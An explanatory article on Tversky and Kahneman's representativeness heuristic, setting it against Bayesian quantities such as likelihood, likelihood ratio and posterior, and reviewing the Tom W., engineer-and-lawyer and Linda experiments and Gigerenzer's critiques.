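# The representativeness heuristic and its likelihood-based definitions

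## The heuristic and the probability terms it is compared with

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed the representativeness heuristic in the early 1970s to explain how people estimate probabilities. They used "heuristic" to mean a mental shortcut that generally serves people well but sometimes leads them into large and predictable errors. People who use this heuristic to judge how probable something is consider how representative it is, or how well it matches the category, population or process in question, and treat the quality of the match as if it were the probability.

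In *Judgment under uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) give the example of Steve, whom a former neighbour describes as shy, withdrawn and helpful, with little interest in people, a need for order and a passion for detail. The task is to judge how likely he is to be a farmer, salesman, airline pilot, librarian or physician. Librarian comes to mind at once because, on Tversky and Kahneman's account, Steve resembles the stereotype of a librarian, and people rank the occupations by probability in the same order as by resemblance. But there are far more farmers than librarians, which ought to affect the probability estimate even though it does not affect how much Steve resembles a librarian.

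In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) later described the mechanism more generally as attribute substitution, drawing partly on work with the psychologist Shane Frederick. A person sets out to assess one attribute of an object (the target attribute) but instead assesses a related one that comes to mind more easily (the heuristic attribute). With Steve, the target is the probability that he is a librarian and the substitute is his resemblance to one. Kahneman thought it highly unlikely that educated people have a concept of probability that coincides with similarity. In his view, they understand the question and "fail to notice that they are answering a different one".

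Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Judgments Of and By Representativeness*, gave two reasons why people judge probability by resemblance: resemblance is easier to evaluate, and the two often go together, though less closely than people believe. The paper's title distinguishes two kinds of judgment. In a judgment *of* representativeness, a person assesses how typical a librarian Steve would be. In a judgment *by* representativeness, the person uses that typicality to estimate how probable it is that Steve is a librarian. The distinction matters because a theory could be right about the first kind of judgment and wrong about the second.

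### Bayes' rule on Steve's case

Applying probability theory to the neighbour's description requires some figures. Let *h* be the hypothesis that Steve is a librarian and *d* the data, which is the description. Suppose he can only be a librarian or a farmer. In a passage from *Thinking, Fast and Slow* quoted by Econlib, Kahneman wrote that the United States has more than 20 male farmers for each male librarian, so imagine a district with 100 librarians and 2,000 farmers, all men. Suppose also, purely for the arithmetic, that neighbours would describe half of the librarians and a tenth of the farmers in the same terms as Steve.

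The base rate, or prior, is P(h), the probability of the hypothesis before anyone considers the description. It is 100 out of 2,100, or about 0.048. The likelihood, P(d|h), is the probability that a man's neighbour would describe him this way if he were a librarian, which is 0.5. The vertical bar means "given". For a farmer, the probability of the same description, P(d|not h), is 0.1. Dividing 0.5 by 0.1 gives the likelihood ratio, 5, which measures how strongly the description favours librarian over farmer.

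None of these is what the question about Steve asks for. That is the posterior, P(h|d), the probability that he is a librarian once the description is known. Here one can find it by counting heads. Fifty librarians and 200 farmers fit the description, so 50 of the 250 men who fit are librarians, and the posterior is 0.2. Bayes' rule gives the same result without a head count:

P(h|d) = P(d|h) × P(h) / P(d)

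The denominator is the overall probability of the description across both librarians and farmers: P(d|h) × P(h) + P(d|not h) × P(not h). With the figures above, the rule gives (0.5 × 1/21) / (0.5 × 1/21 + 0.1 × 20/21) = 0.2.

A second form of the rule uses odds, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds that Steve is a librarian are 1 to 20. The description is five times as common among librarians as among farmers, so the posterior odds are 1 to 4, which is again a probability of 0.2, and Steve is still probably a farmer. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *The Rational Basis of Representativeness*, preferred to take logarithms, so that the log posterior odds are the sum of the log likelihood ratio and the log prior odds. The first term is the contribution of the evidence, and the second is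 the contribution of the base rate.

An early paper on the heuristic, Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), used the odds form of Bayes' rule to work out how people should answer when they read descriptions of engineers and lawyers. Kahneman and Tversky wrote it as O = Q·R, where Q is the prior odds and R is the likelihood ratio, so the likelihood ratio was part of their standard for a correct answer. They gave no such formula for representativeness, which was their explanation of the answers people actually gave.

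It helps to see what happens to each quantity if the district has as many librarians as farmers and nothing else changes.

| Quantity | Question it answers | 20 farmers per librarian | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How common are librarians? | 0.048 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood | How often would neighbours describe a librarian this way? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood ratio | How many times more often than a farmer? | 5 | 5 |
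| Posterior | What share of the men who fit are librarians? | 0.2 | 0.83 |

The likelihood and the likelihood ratio do not change with the base rate, and Tversky and Kahneman described resemblance as unaffected by it too. Either could therefore be what people assess when they judge fit. A person in the original district who reported the likelihood itself would put the probability at 0.5. One who compared the two likelihoods but ignored the number of farmers would put it at 0.83. Both answers are too high, so overestimation alone does not show which quantity people used.

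### P(d|h) and P(h|d)

The likelihood and the posterior can have very different values, though they are easy to confuse because their notation differs only in the order of two letters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with American mortality figures for 2000. About 57% of the people who died that year were 75 or older, which is the likelihood, the probability of being that old given death during the year. Only 8.2% of people that age died, which is the posterior, the probability of death given that age. Age was still good evidence of death, with a likelihood ratio of about 10, but death within a year was so rare overall that multiplying its odds by about ten left it improbable.

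A hypothesis can also have a high posterior probability when the likelihood is low. Suppose that 2% of librarians have published an article on cataloguing, and that one farmer in 100,000 has. The likelihood P(d|h) is only 0.02, but the likelihood ratio is 2,000, and with 20 farmers to each librarian the posterior odds are 100 to 1. A man who has published such an article is therefore almost certainly the librarian. Judged by the likelihood alone, he would seem hardly representative of librarians, but judged by the likelihood ratio, he would seem very representative. The ordinary usage of "representative" does not obviously settle which is right.

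The word "likelihood" adds to the confusion. In everyday English it means probability, and Kahneman and Tversky used it that way when they asked people to rank outcomes by likelihood, so they collected judged probabilities. The statistical sense comes from Ronald Fisher, who defined the term in 1921 to clear up an ambiguity in his own earlier writing, according to *What did Fisher mean by "inverse probability" in 1912--1922?* (Edwards, 1997). Fisher (1935) called likelihood "a mathematical quantity of a different kind" from probability. In Steve's case, the posteriors for librarian and farmer must add up to 1, since he is one or the other, but the likelihoods are 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 0.6. Likelihoods need not add up to 1 because they compare how well hypotheses predict the data and do not divide up belief among them. The law of likelihood is also comparative. As *Introduction to the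 Concept of Likelihood and Its Applications* (Etz, 2018) presents it, data support one hypothesis better than another if the first has the higher likelihood.

Psychologists call the mistake of reporting P(d|h) as P(h|d) the inverse fallacy, the conversion error or the Fisherian algorithm, among other names. If people make this mistake, their answers for two exhaustive alternatives should add up to the sum of the likelihoods, which for Steve would be 0.6. Villejoubert and Mandel found this pattern in an experiment summarised in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*. People's totals were below 1 when the likelihoods summed to less than 1, and above 1 when they summed to more.

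Even trained people can reverse a conditional probability. In the survey behind *Misinterpretations of P-values and statistical tests persists among researchers and professionals*, the most common error was to read a statistically significant result as information about the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis holds, so this error also reverses a conditional probability. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, lists the same fallacy in studies of groups as different as Italian academic psychologists and American surgical residents. But nobody in these surveys was comparing a person with a stereotype, so people can evidently reverse a conditional probability without relying on resemblance.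 Further evidence is needed to show that judging Steve by resemblance is the same mistake.

A rival explanation of base-rate neglect, the habit of giving base rates less weight than Bayes' rule requires, uses the likelihood ratio instead of the likelihood. *Empirical Bayes Methods, Evidentialism, and the Inferential Roles They Play* attributes the neglect to people mistaking a question about belief for one about evidence. For example, a positive result on an accurate test for a rare disease is strong evidence that the patient has the disease, but the patient may still be more likely healthy than ill. The question of how strongly the result points to the disease has a correct answer that leaves out the base rate. This substitution is much like Kahneman's, except that here the easier question has an exact mathematical counterpart, the likelihood ratio.

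### Naming a heuristic and specifying it

Saying that people judge probability by representativeness names a process but does not specify it. A specification is a formula or algorithm that gives the inputs, what people compute from them, and the judgment that should result. This makes the claim easier to prove wrong, because anyone can try new inputs and check whether people's judgments match the predictions.

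Kahneman and Tversky argued that they did not need to define representativeness in advance, because it can be measured by asking people to judge it. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, objected that a one-word label was being used as an explanation, and asked for precise process models that could turn out false. Kahneman conceded in 2002 that the 1974 article had not defined a heuristic, though he thought the omission harmless. The definition he supplied, attribute substitution, specifies which attribute people substitute for which, but not what resemblance consists of.

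Suppose the alternative to librarian in Steve's case is archivist instead of farmer, and that neighbours would describe half of all archivists in the same terms. The likelihood of the description for a librarian is still 0.5, but the likelihood ratio drops from 5 to 1 because the description is now equally likely for both occupations. If representativeness is a likelihood, people's ratings of how representative Steve is of librarians should stay the same when the experimenter changes the alternative, and a change in the ratings would be evidence against this definition. If representativeness is a likelihood ratio, the ratings should fall. Tenenbaum and Griffiths openly accepted that, on their definition, one cannot compute how representative an observation is without specifying which alternatives the observer has in mind.

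The likelihood ratio also depends on what counts as *d*. In the calculation above, *d* was the neighbour's description. If the neighbour were careless, that description would be nearly as common among farmers as among librarians, which would pull the ratio towards 1. According to Tversky and Kahneman, resemblance takes no account of how reliable a description is. Equating resemblance with the likelihood ratio therefore requires assuming that people take the traits at face value and ask how often librarians *are* shy and orderly, not how often neighbours describe them that way. A formula must also specify a direction, since Tversky and Kahneman allowed that one can ask either whether a person is representative of librarians or whether the occupation of librarian is representative of the person.

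A condition that Tversky and Kahneman set in 1981 raises a more awkward difficulty. For representativeness to explain judgments of probability, they wrote, people should not assess it using impressions of probability or frequency. Otherwise the explanation is circular. Since a likelihood is itself a probability, anyone who identifies representativeness with P(d|h), or with a ratio built from it, needs to explain how people arrive at that number without first making the sort of judgment the heuristic was meant to explain.

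Representativeness might be identified with a likelihood, a likelihood ratio or some other quantity from probability theory, and these candidates can be compared by which of the reported errors they explain. Base-rate neglect is the least informative test, since any quantity that omits P(h) predicts it. It is also unclear whether one quantity is enough to explain even base-rate neglect. Branch and Hegdé (2023), in *Toward a more nuanced understanding of probability estimation biases*, gave 23 people the base rate, hit rate and false-alarm rate for problems about mammograms, breathalysers and snipers, and found that no single factor accounted for more than 53% of the variance that their models could explain. The sample was small, and because the problems offered no stereotype to match, the result bears more on numerical reasoning than on cases like Steve's. Other kinds of error separate the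 candidates. People sometimes judge a conjunction, "A and B", to be more probable than B alone, which no assignment of probabilities permits. They also judge some sequences of coin tosses to be more probable than others of the same length, although a fair coin produces them all equally often.

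## What Kahneman and Tversky proposed and the experiments behind it

Kahneman and Tversky defined the heuristic in 1972 in *Subjective probability* (reprinted 1982). By their definition, a person who uses it judges the probability of an uncertain event or a sample by how far it is "similar in essential properties to its parent population" and how far it "reflects the salient features of the process by which it is generated".

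If half of a population are men, a sample of 100 people resembles it when about half of them are men. Random draws are irregular, so people also expect a random sample to look irregular. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) suggested that a sample of 53 men and 47 women may therefore seem more representative than one of 50 and 50, although the even split is more probable. They had made the same point about chance sequences in 1973, saying that the sequence people pick as most probable has the right proportions and also looks random.

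In their 1973 paper on prediction, Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people who have some evidence about an individual, such as a personality sketch, order the possible outcomes by how well each one represents that evidence. The 1972 definition concerns the probability of a sample given a known population, which is a likelihood. In the 1973 version, the population is unknown and has to be judged from the description. The probability that the person belongs to a given population is a posterior, so it depends on the base rate. *Representativeness and fallacies of probability judgment*, a review of the evidence, makes much the same distinction and concludes that ignoring base rates is conceptually distinct from using the heuristic.

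### Tom W.

The 1973 paper begins with an outcome-ranking design, in which separate groups judged the same outcomes, nine fields of graduate study, by base rate, similarity or probability. One group of 69 people estimated the percentage of first-year graduate students in the United States in each field. Another group of 65 read a sketch of a student called Tom W. and ranked the fields by how similar he was to the typical student in each. The sketch described an intelligent but uncreative man who liked order and tidy systems, wrote dull prose with the occasional corny pun, and had little sympathy for other people.

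The remaining group, 114 graduate students in psychology, read the same sketch and ranked the fields by the probability that Tom W. was now studying each one. Kahneman and Tversky also told them that a psychologist had written the sketch during Tom's last year of high school, based on projective tests, which assess personality through responses to ambiguous material such as inkblots. In the table, a rank of 1 means the most similar or the most probable field.

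| Field | Mean estimated share of students | Mean similarity rank | Mean probability rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Business administration | 15% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Physical and life sciences | 12% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Law | 9% | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Medicine | 8% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
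| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |

The similarity and probability rankings are nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.97. Judged probability correlated −0.65 with the estimated base rate, so the psychology students tended to rank the larger fields as less probable. (In his Nobel lecture, Kahneman gave −0.65 as the correlation between similarity and base rate, but with rankings this close the two figures could not differ much.) The correlation with base rate is negative partly because Kahneman and Tversky wrote the sketch to fit the smaller fields.

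The rankings alone do not show that the students made a mistake. More than 95% of them thought Tom W. was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, even though the estimated base rates favoured humanities and education by about 3 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, that answer is correct if a computer science student is more than about three times as likely to fit the sketch as a humanities or education student, which is quite possible if the sketch is accurate.

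The argument that the students made an error therefore depends on the sketch being a poor guide, and Kahneman and Tversky checked whether the students thought it was. They asked how often someone could pick the right field on the first try from different kinds of information. The median answer was 23% for projective tests, compared with 53% for high-school seniors' own reports of their interests and plans. By the first group's estimates, someone who ignored the sketch and always chose humanities and education would have been right 20% of the time. So by their own estimates, the students had little to go on besides the base rates, but they ranked the fields as if the sketch were reliable.

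A further study varied the stated accuracy directly. Participants read five short sketches of ninth-grade boys who were now graduate students. One group read that people like them picked the right field from such sketches about 55% of the time, and another read that they did so about 27% of the time. The second group should have moved its rankings of the fields closer to the base rates, but they were hardly any closer. Their average correlation with the base rates was 0.16, against 0.13 in the high-accuracy group. The second group was less confident, giving its first choices a 0.56 chance of being right on average, compared with 0.70 in the other group, although even 0.56 was twice the figure it had read. *Representativeness and fallacies of probability judgment* reports a similar pattern more widely, in which people take account of base rates and predictability when they judge their confidence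 but often not when they judge the probability itself.

For each of the five sketches, the correlation between judged probability and similarity was at least 0.88. The correlation between judged probability and the base rate ranged from −0.35 to 0.62, depending on whether the fields that the boy resembled were large or small. This is better evidence than the single negative figure for Tom W., because judged probability followed similarity whether its correlation with the base rate was positive or negative.

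The participants did know roughly how large the fields were. When they ranked the same fields for a student called Don, about whom they were told nothing, their probability judgments correlated with the estimated base rates at 0.74.

### Engineers and lawyers

The people who judged Tom W. had to think of the base rates themselves, and perhaps they did not. In their next study, Kahneman and Tversky put the base rates in the instructions. They told 85 participants that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the hundred. Half the participants estimated the probability that each man was an engineer and half the probability that he was a lawyer, which made no difference to the results. They were offered a bonus for coming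 close to the estimates of an expert panel.

One of the descriptions was of Jack, a careful and conservative man of 45 who took no interest in politics and spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Nobody can say exactly how much more common such men are among engineers than among lawyers, but the experiment does not require that number. Both groups read the same description, so the likelihood ratio R is the same for both and cancels out when one divides the posterior odds in one group by those in the other:

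(R × 70/30) / (R × 30/70) = (7/3) / (3/7) ≈ 5.44

For every description, then, the group told there were 70 engineers should give odds of the person being an engineer that are 5.44 times those given by the group told there were 30. If the 30-engineer group gives Jack a 50% chance of being an engineer (odds of 1 to 1), the 70-engineer group should give him about an 84% chance.

The actual judgments averaged 50% and 55% over the five descriptions. The difference was statistically significant, so the base rate had some effect, but for every description the difference between the medians was closer to zero than to the value Bayes' rule requires.

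People used the base rate when they had no description of the man, but neglected it when they had an uninformative one. The groups correctly gave 30% and 70% for a man drawn at random with no description. They also read about Dick, a married man of 30 with no children, who was able, motivated, promising and well liked by his colleagues. Kahneman and Tversky had written this description to reveal nothing about his profession. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the right answer is again the base rate, but the median answer was 50% in both groups.

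Someone who judged only by resemblance and found that Dick fits both professions equally well would say 50%. But people may also say 50% when they have no idea, so this answer is stronger evidence that they neglected the base rate than that they judged by resemblance. The whole experiment has the same weakness, because no group rated how similar Jack or Dick was to an engineer. It measured the neglect of base rates but not the similarity that supposedly caused it, whereas the Tom W. study measured both.

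Kahneman and Tversky thought people would sometimes use base rates. They expected extreme base rates to have some effect even where the stereotypes were clear. They also expected people to use base rates when the outcomes were sections of a scale rather than distinct types. For instance, there is no clear stereotype of a student who wins a fellowship, and the proportion who win one shows how good a student has to be. They left it to later research to establish exactly when people use base rates.

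### Linda

Someone who neglects a base rate might still be right if the evidence is strong enough. In their next experiments, Kahneman and Tversky looked for judgments that no evidence could justify. They relied on the conjunction rule, under which "A and B" cannot be more probable than B alone, because every case of "A and B" is also a case of B. Similarity does not follow this rule, since a blue square can be more similar to a blue circle than to a circle.

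Tversky and Kahneman first tested the idea in Jerusalem in 1974. They gave 184 people four personality sketches, each of which fitted an occupation but clashed with a political party, or the reverse. Some people ranked a list that included the clashing label alone, and others ranked a list that combined it with the fitting label, such as a cab driver who belongs to the Labor Party. The combination ranked higher than the clashing label in both representativeness and probability. Across the sketches, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.96.

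The English version became much better known. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and had taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Eight statements about her present life followed, and the three that mattered were that she was active in the feminist movement, that she was a bank teller, and that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

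A group of 88 undergraduates ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each class. As predicted, 85% ranked the active feminist highest, the feminist bank teller next and the bank teller last. Tversky and Kahneman saw nothing wrong with this order, since giving one thing a feature that another already has makes the two more alike. For example, drawing eyebrows on a simple face makes it more similar to another face with eyebrows.

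Other participants ranked the statements by probability, where the same order breaks the conjunction rule. Among undergraduates with no statistical background, 89% ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller, as did 90% of graduate and medical students who had taken at least one statistics course and 85% of doctoral students in decision science. The mean ranks for probability and resemblance correlated at 0.98. A second sketch, about a dull accountant called Bill who might play jazz as a hobby, gave similar results.

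Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to notice the problem once both statements were on the same list, but people did not. Among undergraduates who had not studied statistics, the feminist bank teller had a mean rank of 3.3 and the bank teller 4.4, relative to the five other statements. The means were the same whether one person ranked both or different people ranked each. The result from different people also weakens the objection that people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, because that reading is much less natural when the feminist bank teller is not on the list.

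In a series of further tests, Tversky and Kahneman tried to make the relation between the two statements impossible to miss.

| Task | Participants | Share favouring the feminist bank teller |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each on a nine-point scale | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate it against "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
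| Choose one of the two statements to bet on, for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate the probability of each on a nine-point scale | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

They also showed 58 undergraduates an argument for each answer. One was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the other was that Linda resembles an active feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. The resemblance argument convinced 65% of them.

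Practising doctors made the same error in their own field. In one of five problems, a woman had a blood clot in the lung, for which shortness of breath is a typical symptom and partial paralysis a very untypical one. The 103 internists tended to judge the two symptoms together more probable than the paralysis alone. Across the five problems, an average of 91% of direct comparisons broke the conjunction rule. A separate group of 32 doctors had ranked the symptoms by how representative they were of the patient's condition, and their rankings correlated above 0.95 with judged probability for every problem.

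Chandrashekar and colleagues later ran a preregistered replication with 1,032 people, prompted by a dispute over whether the conjunction effect comes from the ambiguity of the word "and". They found the effect again in the Linda problem, and those results were consistent with the representativeness explanation.

Representativeness may explain why the wrong answer is attractive, but something else has to explain why the percentages in the table differ so much. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller just as much when people bet as when they rate probabilities, yet the error rate fell from 85% to 56% with the bet, and to 36% among graduate students on the rating task.

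### From exclusive reliance to strong influence

By 1981, two years before they published these tests, Tversky and Kahneman had weakened their claim. In a research bulletin of October 1972, they had written that people often apply the heuristic "with little or no regard" for prior probability. The version published the following July was less guarded and described intuitive predictions as "insensitive" to prior probability. In *Judgments Of and By Representativeness*, they called it an "extreme hypothesis" that some judgments of probability depend exclusively on representativeness. They now thought that most of the data supported a more moderate hypothesis, in which representativeness strongly influences these judgments but does not completely dominate them.

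Kahneman and Tversky compared the heuristic to one subroutine in a flexible computer program, which can run alongside others. On this view, factors that affect representativeness but should not affect probability will have a large effect on people's answers, while factors that should matter but do not affect representativeness, such as the base rate, will have too little effect. The size of the errors depends on the problem, the design of the experiment, the participants' training and any hints in the wording.

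The moderate version fits the evidence better. Even in 1973, the base rate shifted the average judgment about engineers by five percentage points, which would not have happened if people relied only on resemblance. But the moderate version also predicts less, because it doesn't specify how much weight people will give to the base rate. Critics emphasized this when they asked whether anyone could test the heuristic at all.

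The 1981 report also separated two hypotheses that had shared a name. The first is that people expect even a small sample to resemble its population closely and to look random. The second is the heuristic itself, that people use representativeness to judge probability. Tversky and Kahneman considered the two conceptually independent. A person could have mistaken expectations about small samples without ever judging a stranger's occupation by resemblance, or the reverse, so evidence for one hypothesis is not necessarily evidence for the other.

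The report then asked what representativeness is a relation between, and gave four answers.

| Relation | Example | What mainly determines representativeness |
|---|---|---|
| A value and a distribution | An income and the incomes of college professors | How frequent people think the value is |
| An instance and a category | John Updike and American writers | Similarity to other members of the category |
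| A sample and a population | Psychology students and the whole student body | Similarity, including range and variability |
| An effect and a cause | A policy and the president who adopts it | Beliefs about what causes what |

A representative instance differs from a representative sample. A man whose height, weight, age and income all match the national averages is representative of the population, but a hundred men exactly like him are not, because they show none of its variety. Tversky and Kahneman also distinguished typical instances from ideal ones. They suggested that New York is the prototype of an American city, but that people would more readily name Cincinnati as a typical one.

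Representativeness may not involve resemblance at all when it relates causes to effects. In one study, 93 people ranked events that might happen in 1981. Federal support for unwed mothers seemed out of character for President Reagan, while cutting support to local government seemed very much in character. When asked about probability, 68% ranked the two together above support for unwed mothers alone. This is the same error as in the Linda problem, but here people judged what Reagan was disposed to do, not whether a policy resembled him. Any formula for representativeness therefore has to cover causal beliefs as well as similarity, or it will apply to only some of the cases Tversky and Kahneman had in mind.

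Tversky and Kahneman set the condition that people should not assess representativeness from impressions of frequency. The relation between a value and a distribution conflicts with this condition, because they wrote that a value's representativeness depends mainly on what people know about the frequency distribution. If so, the representativeness of an income can hardly explain how probable people think that income is. The heuristic is easier to defend for categories like Linda's, where similarity need not match frequency.

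In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman added that a feature can be representative of a class because it is diagnostic, meaning much more common in that class than in a relevant comparison class. This description is close to a likelihood ratio, though they did not turn it into a formula.

### Attribute substitution

In the 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman also changed their account of how the heuristic operates. They described representativeness as a "natural assessment", something people evaluate routinely as they take in events and messages, even when not asked to. People who hear that Woody Allen's aunt had hoped he would become a dentist immediately compare him with their idea of a dentist, which is presumably why they find the thought funny. If they are then asked about probability, they already have the result of that comparison. Earlier discussions had treated the heuristic mainly as a deliberate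 strategy or a misreading of the task, but the new account allowed it to affect people who did not intend to use it.

Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, made this the basis of a general model called attribute substitution, in which representativeness is only one of many attributes that can replace the one a person set out to judge. The model also covers questions unrelated to probability. In one survey that Kahneman cites, students reported how happy they were with their lives and then how many dates they had been on in the past month. The two answers were almost uncorrelated. When the question about dates came first, the correlation rose to 0.66, apparently because students who had just thought about their love lives used their feelings about them to answer the question about life in general.

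The model also accounts for people who answer correctly. It divides thinking into fast, automatic operations, called System 1, and slow, deliberate ones, called System 2. System 1 produces the impression that Linda is like a feminist bank teller, and System 2 may correct it or accept it. Kahneman gives examples of such corrections. A person might reflect that Tom W. does seem like a librarian but that far more students are in the humanities, and adjust the ranking. With Linda, a person who recalls the conjunction rule needs no adjustment, because the rule settles the question. On this account, graduate students made fewer errors because more of them thought of the rule, although they found Linda's resemblance as obvious as anyone else did.

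People who know a statistical rule can still fail to use it, because it has to come to mind at the right moment. The research began with a survey that showed this. Kahneman and Frederick report that 84 participants at two psychology meetings in 1969, including several who had written statistics textbooks, put too much confidence in the results of small samples. Most of them could have worked out the correct answers with a pencil and paper. Kahneman also describes research showing that people reason statistically most often about games of chance, sometimes about sport, and rarely about the psychology of individuals, which is the subject of the questions about Tom W., Jack and Linda.

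Kahneman still considered the outcome-ranking design the best evidence for substitution. If people replace probability with similarity, a group ranking outcomes by probability should give the same ranking as a group ranking them by similarity. The correlations between the two rankings were close to perfect for Tom W. and Linda. Kahneman wrote that stronger support "could hardly be imagined", and was surprised that it had not been acknowledged in later debates about the heuristics.

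## Why the verbal account is hard to test

Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, repeatedly criticised Kahneman and Tversky's work in print, and in 1996 *Psychological Review* published their reply and his answer. The philosopher Vranas (2000), in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, sorted the objections into three groups. The empirical objection is that certain errors shrink when experimenters reword the questions. The normative objection is that the answers may not be errors at all. The methodological objection is that a term as vague as "representativeness" explains little. Vranas argued against the normative objections but thought the methodological ones were "on the right track". The methodological objections matter most for testing the heuristic, because they apply whether or not people's answers are errors.

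### A label or a process

Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, argued that the heuristic merely redescribes the result it is supposed to explain. In the engineer and lawyer problem, he wrote, the resemblance between Jack and an engineer is a likelihood, so saying that people use representativeness only restates the finding that they use the likelihood and neglect the base rate.

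This argument assumes that resemblance is a likelihood, which Kahneman and Tversky had not said. If resemblance is something else, the explanation is no longer empty, but resemblance still needs a definition. The charge of emptiness is also stronger for the Jack study than for the Tom W. study, because only the Tom W. study measured resemblance separately.

Gigerenzer cited Michael Birnbaum's work on a problem in which a witness identifies the colour of a cab as an example of what he wanted instead. Birnbaum based his models of the judgment on how a witness might decide what to report, including which kind of mistake the witness would try to avoid. Researchers following Kahneman and Tversky had run many studies of the same problem but, as far as Gigerenzer could see, had not produced a single model of the process.

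In a postscript to their reply, *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) compared their heuristics to the Gestalt rules of perception, which describe how people group what they see, for example by similarity. These rules do not predict the grouping in every display, but they outlasted early attempts to turn them into models, and psychologists still find them valuable. Gigerenzer answered that an indeterminate theory may be worse than a wrong one, because nobody can disprove or improve an indeterminate theory.

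The Gestalt comparison is fair, but it also shows the difficulty, because a rule of grouping by similarity is most useful when no other rule opposes it. The experiments on the representativeness heuristic deliberately set resemblance against base rates or logic, where a qualitative rule gives the least guidance. Keren and Teigen (2004), in *Yet Another Look at the Heuristics and Biases Approach*, accepted that critics had found the concept underspecified, but thought it fair to see the heuristics as a device for suggesting ideas. They compared this with Einstein, who called his 1905 paper on light "heuristic" because he considered it only a useful approximation. This is a reasonable defence of the research programme, but it means no longer claiming that the heuristic is already a theory that data could confirm.

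### When people use the heuristic

Before Kahneman and Tversky's work, Ward Edwards and other psychologists had found the opposite of base-rate neglect, which they called conservatism. Their participants revised their initial probabilities too little when they saw new evidence. Gigerenzer objected that researchers could explain both results after the fact. They attributed neglect of the base rate to representativeness and overreliance on it to anchoring. Anchoring is another of Kahneman and Tversky's heuristics, in which people start from one value and adjust it too little.

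Suppose a group has 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and a description is four times as common among the engineers as among the lawyers. The odds that a person who fits it is an engineer are 4 × 30/70, a probability of about 63%. Representativeness can explain an answer of 80%, which ignores the base rate, and anchoring can explain an answer of 40%, which stays close to it. No wrong answer counts against a theory unless the theory specifies in advance which heuristic people will use.

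Kahneman and Tversky replied that they had never thought people used the same heuristic regardless of a problem's content or wording. They listed conditions under which people give base rates more weight: when the base rate comes after the description, when it changes from trial to trial, and when experimenters encourage people to think like statisticians. They summarized the evidence as showing that people generally underweight stated base rates but do not ignore them. But these conditions came from experiments, not from the definition of representativeness. How closely Jack matches an engineer, for example, does not depend on whether the base rate comes before or after his description.

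The description of Dick, which fits both professions equally well, raises the same problem. Gigerenzer collected the studies that had used it. If people relied entirely on the base rate, the answers of the groups told of 30 and 70 engineers should differ by 40 percentage points. They differed by about 0 or 1 point when people judged five or six descriptions, by 18 when they judged two, and by between 24 and 37 when Dick came first. The figure of 37 comes from a study with only four people in each relevant condition, and its test of the order effect did not reach statistical significance. The order of the descriptions does not change how much Dick resembles an engineer. If the heuristic allows people to turn to the base rate when resemblance favours neither profession, then answers of 50% and answers that match the base rate are both consistent with it.

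### Random drawing and football scores

Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, tested whether people use base rates more when they can see that the base rates are relevant. A base rate of 30% applies to Jack only if someone drew his description at random from the whole group. In ordinary life, the strangers whose professions people guess are rarely drawn at random. Kahneman and Tversky had also written the descriptions themselves, although they told participants otherwise.

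The experimenters gave 97 students at the University of Constance descriptions of six men. About half the students read that the descriptions had been drawn at random. The others watched the experimenter fold ten sheets of paper, three or seven of them marked as engineers, and put them in an urn, and then drew one themselves. Every sheet in a given urn carried the same description, so that all the students judged the same six men. To measure how far the answers were from Bayes' rule, the experimenters took each answer from the group with 70% engineers, calculated what that person should have said with 30%, and compared the average with the 30% group's actual answers.

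| Measure | Read that the draw was random | Drew the description |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between base-rate groups | 9.8 points | 17.3 points |
| Average distance from Bayes' rule | 18.4 points | 10.1 points |
| Base-rate use (0 = neglect, 1 = Bayes' rule) | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Difference between groups for Dick | 1.2 points | 17.8 points |
| People who reported using resemblance alone | 26% | 14% |

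The third row is the first row divided by the sum of the first two. Drawing the description therefore moved people from about a third of the way towards Bayes' rule to nearly two thirds of the way.

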